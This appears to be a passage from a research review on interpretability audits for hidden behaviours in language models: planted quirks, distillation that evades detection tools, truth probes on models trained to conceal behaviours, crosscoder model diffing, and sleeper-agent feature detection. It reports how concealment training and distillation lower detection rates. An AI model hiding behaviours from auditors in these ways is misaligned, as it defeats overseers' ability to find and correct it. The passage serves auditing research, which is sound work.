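Narrow fine-tuning can leave a similarly obvious trace. If researchers subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text, the difference often reveals what the fine-tuning was about. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how far such results depend on the training method. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting each so that almost all versions showed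 the quirk about equally often.

The tools detected quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others, and the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into OLMo's original DPO data, usually produced models whose quirks were among the hardest to detect. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested.

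They also trained a model with another architecture on the first model's replies to pass on each quirk. These students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the teachers and 16.3% of the time in the students. A distilled model can therefore copy a behaviour closely while tools that found it in the teacher mostly fail on the student.

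*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that tools can also look worse on model organisms than they would on real models. The study examined the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were predictions of the next word. Across 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained, the lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

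There was a similar pattern in 80 models trained to follow a hidden decision rule. When these models were retrained with DPO instead of SFT, the ones whose general abilities improved most also tended to become more readable. Differences between the three quirks could explain part of the first correlation. Still, it seems that narrow training can make a hidden behaviour artificially easy to find, while damage from the training can make it artificially hard, so an auditor cannot correct for both by discounting every result.

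### Frozen probes on model organisms

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested probes without refitting them. They gave Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B four of the hidden behaviours from AuditBench by training on synthetic documents. One version of each model learned from the documents after post-training, as is usual. For the other, they trained the base model on the documents, recorded the change in its weights, Δ, and added it to the post-trained weights:

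$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta.$$

The researchers fitted truth probes on the original post-trained models, then used them to distinguish real people, companies and other entities from fictional ones. The table shows the probes' AUC before the training, after training on the documents, and after further training to conceal the behaviour.

| Model | Original | Documents: usual / grafted | Concealment: usual / grafted |
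|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.83 |

The probes stayed nearly as accurate in Llama but lost much of their accuracy in Qwen, especially after the usual training. An auditor who had tested them on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

A probe's AUC can fall even if the probe still works. After the usual training, Qwen put the probability that Harry Potter was real at 55%, up from 1%. If the model now treats fiction as fact, a probe that correctly reads what the model treats as true should score worse against the real facts. This probably explains part of the drop, but the probe and the model's answers changed differently. In its answers, the model gave made-up entities a much higher probability of being real, whereas the probe mainly gave real entities a lower one.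 Some of the drop may therefore come from a change in how the model represents truth.

### Searching for what two models do not share

Most proxy studies look for similarities, but an auditor may care more about what is present only in the target. Dedicated feature crosscoders search for this directly. Since ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, the new design, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divides the dictionary in advance into a set *A* for the first model, a set *B* for the second and a shared set *S*. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss for one pair of activations is

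$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i\in A\cup S} f_i d_i^A\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i\in B\cup S} f_i d_i^B\Big\rVert^2.$$

A feature in *A* cannot help to reconstruct the second model, so training no longer pushes it to become shared.

The researchers first tried this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The new design found more of these than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives. The researchers argue that this is a good trade-off for an audit, since a person can check a false positive but not a feature the method never found.

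The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One of the features reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Adding its direction made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while subtracting it made the normally evasive model answer more truthfully. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a feature that controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not expected this difference, so it is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

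Most of the reserved features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Some useful ones, including the one for American exceptionalism, appeared in only some training runs. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers used a linear map to transfer it to the other model and compared the effects of steering. But a map fitted on text with poor coverage can also fail to transfer a shared feature, making it look exclusive. Even when a direction is exclusive to one model, the other may represent the same concept in another form.

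In an audit, the method would use the proxy, a well-studied open model, as a point of comparison with the frontier model rather than a substitute for it. The comparison would give the auditor a list of features to test.

### Access to the target

The auditor still needs the target's activations to train such a crosscoder, learn a map, test a probe or check that the target uses a feature. Without them, the auditor cannot test the last three premises of the argument from proxy to target, however thoroughly they study the proxy.

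Comparing the models' answers is only a partial substitute. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a test of two methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method detected this assumption from the model's answers. Both correctly reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

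Auditors with more access can also use better tools. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, describes a method for separating the effects of new training data from those of a changed model. In early experiments, the method was more sensitive to sleeper-agent features than a crosscoder was. But it requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Szablewski and colleagues also got their strongest results by comparing a model with the one it came from, but they point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

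### How far to rely on proxies

The main argument for proxy research is that it can measure a tool's failures. If an SAE shows nothing suspicious in a frontier model, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is safe or the SAE missed something. In a model organism, researchers already know the answer, so they can count the misses. Independent groups can also repeat each other's work on open models, which are the source of most of what is known about probes, maps and crosscoders.

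The main argument against relying on proxies is that those failure rates may not apply to the target. In AuditBench, average success across all the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviours and their concealment. Nobody knows what the success rate would be on a frontier model that had learned to hide something, or whether it would fall within that range. A report that a tool "detects hidden objectives" could therefore reassure people about models on which the tool fails.

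Developers could narrow this gap by planting known behaviours in copies of the frontier model. They would use several training methods, including some that mix the behaviour into ordinary post-training data. Auditors would then apply the same tools to the original and all the copies, without knowing which copies had been altered. Because the copies would share the original's architecture, scale and most of its training, the tools' failure rates on them would be far more relevant than those from a small open model. However, these rates would only cover planted behaviours, and unplanned ones could be harder to find.
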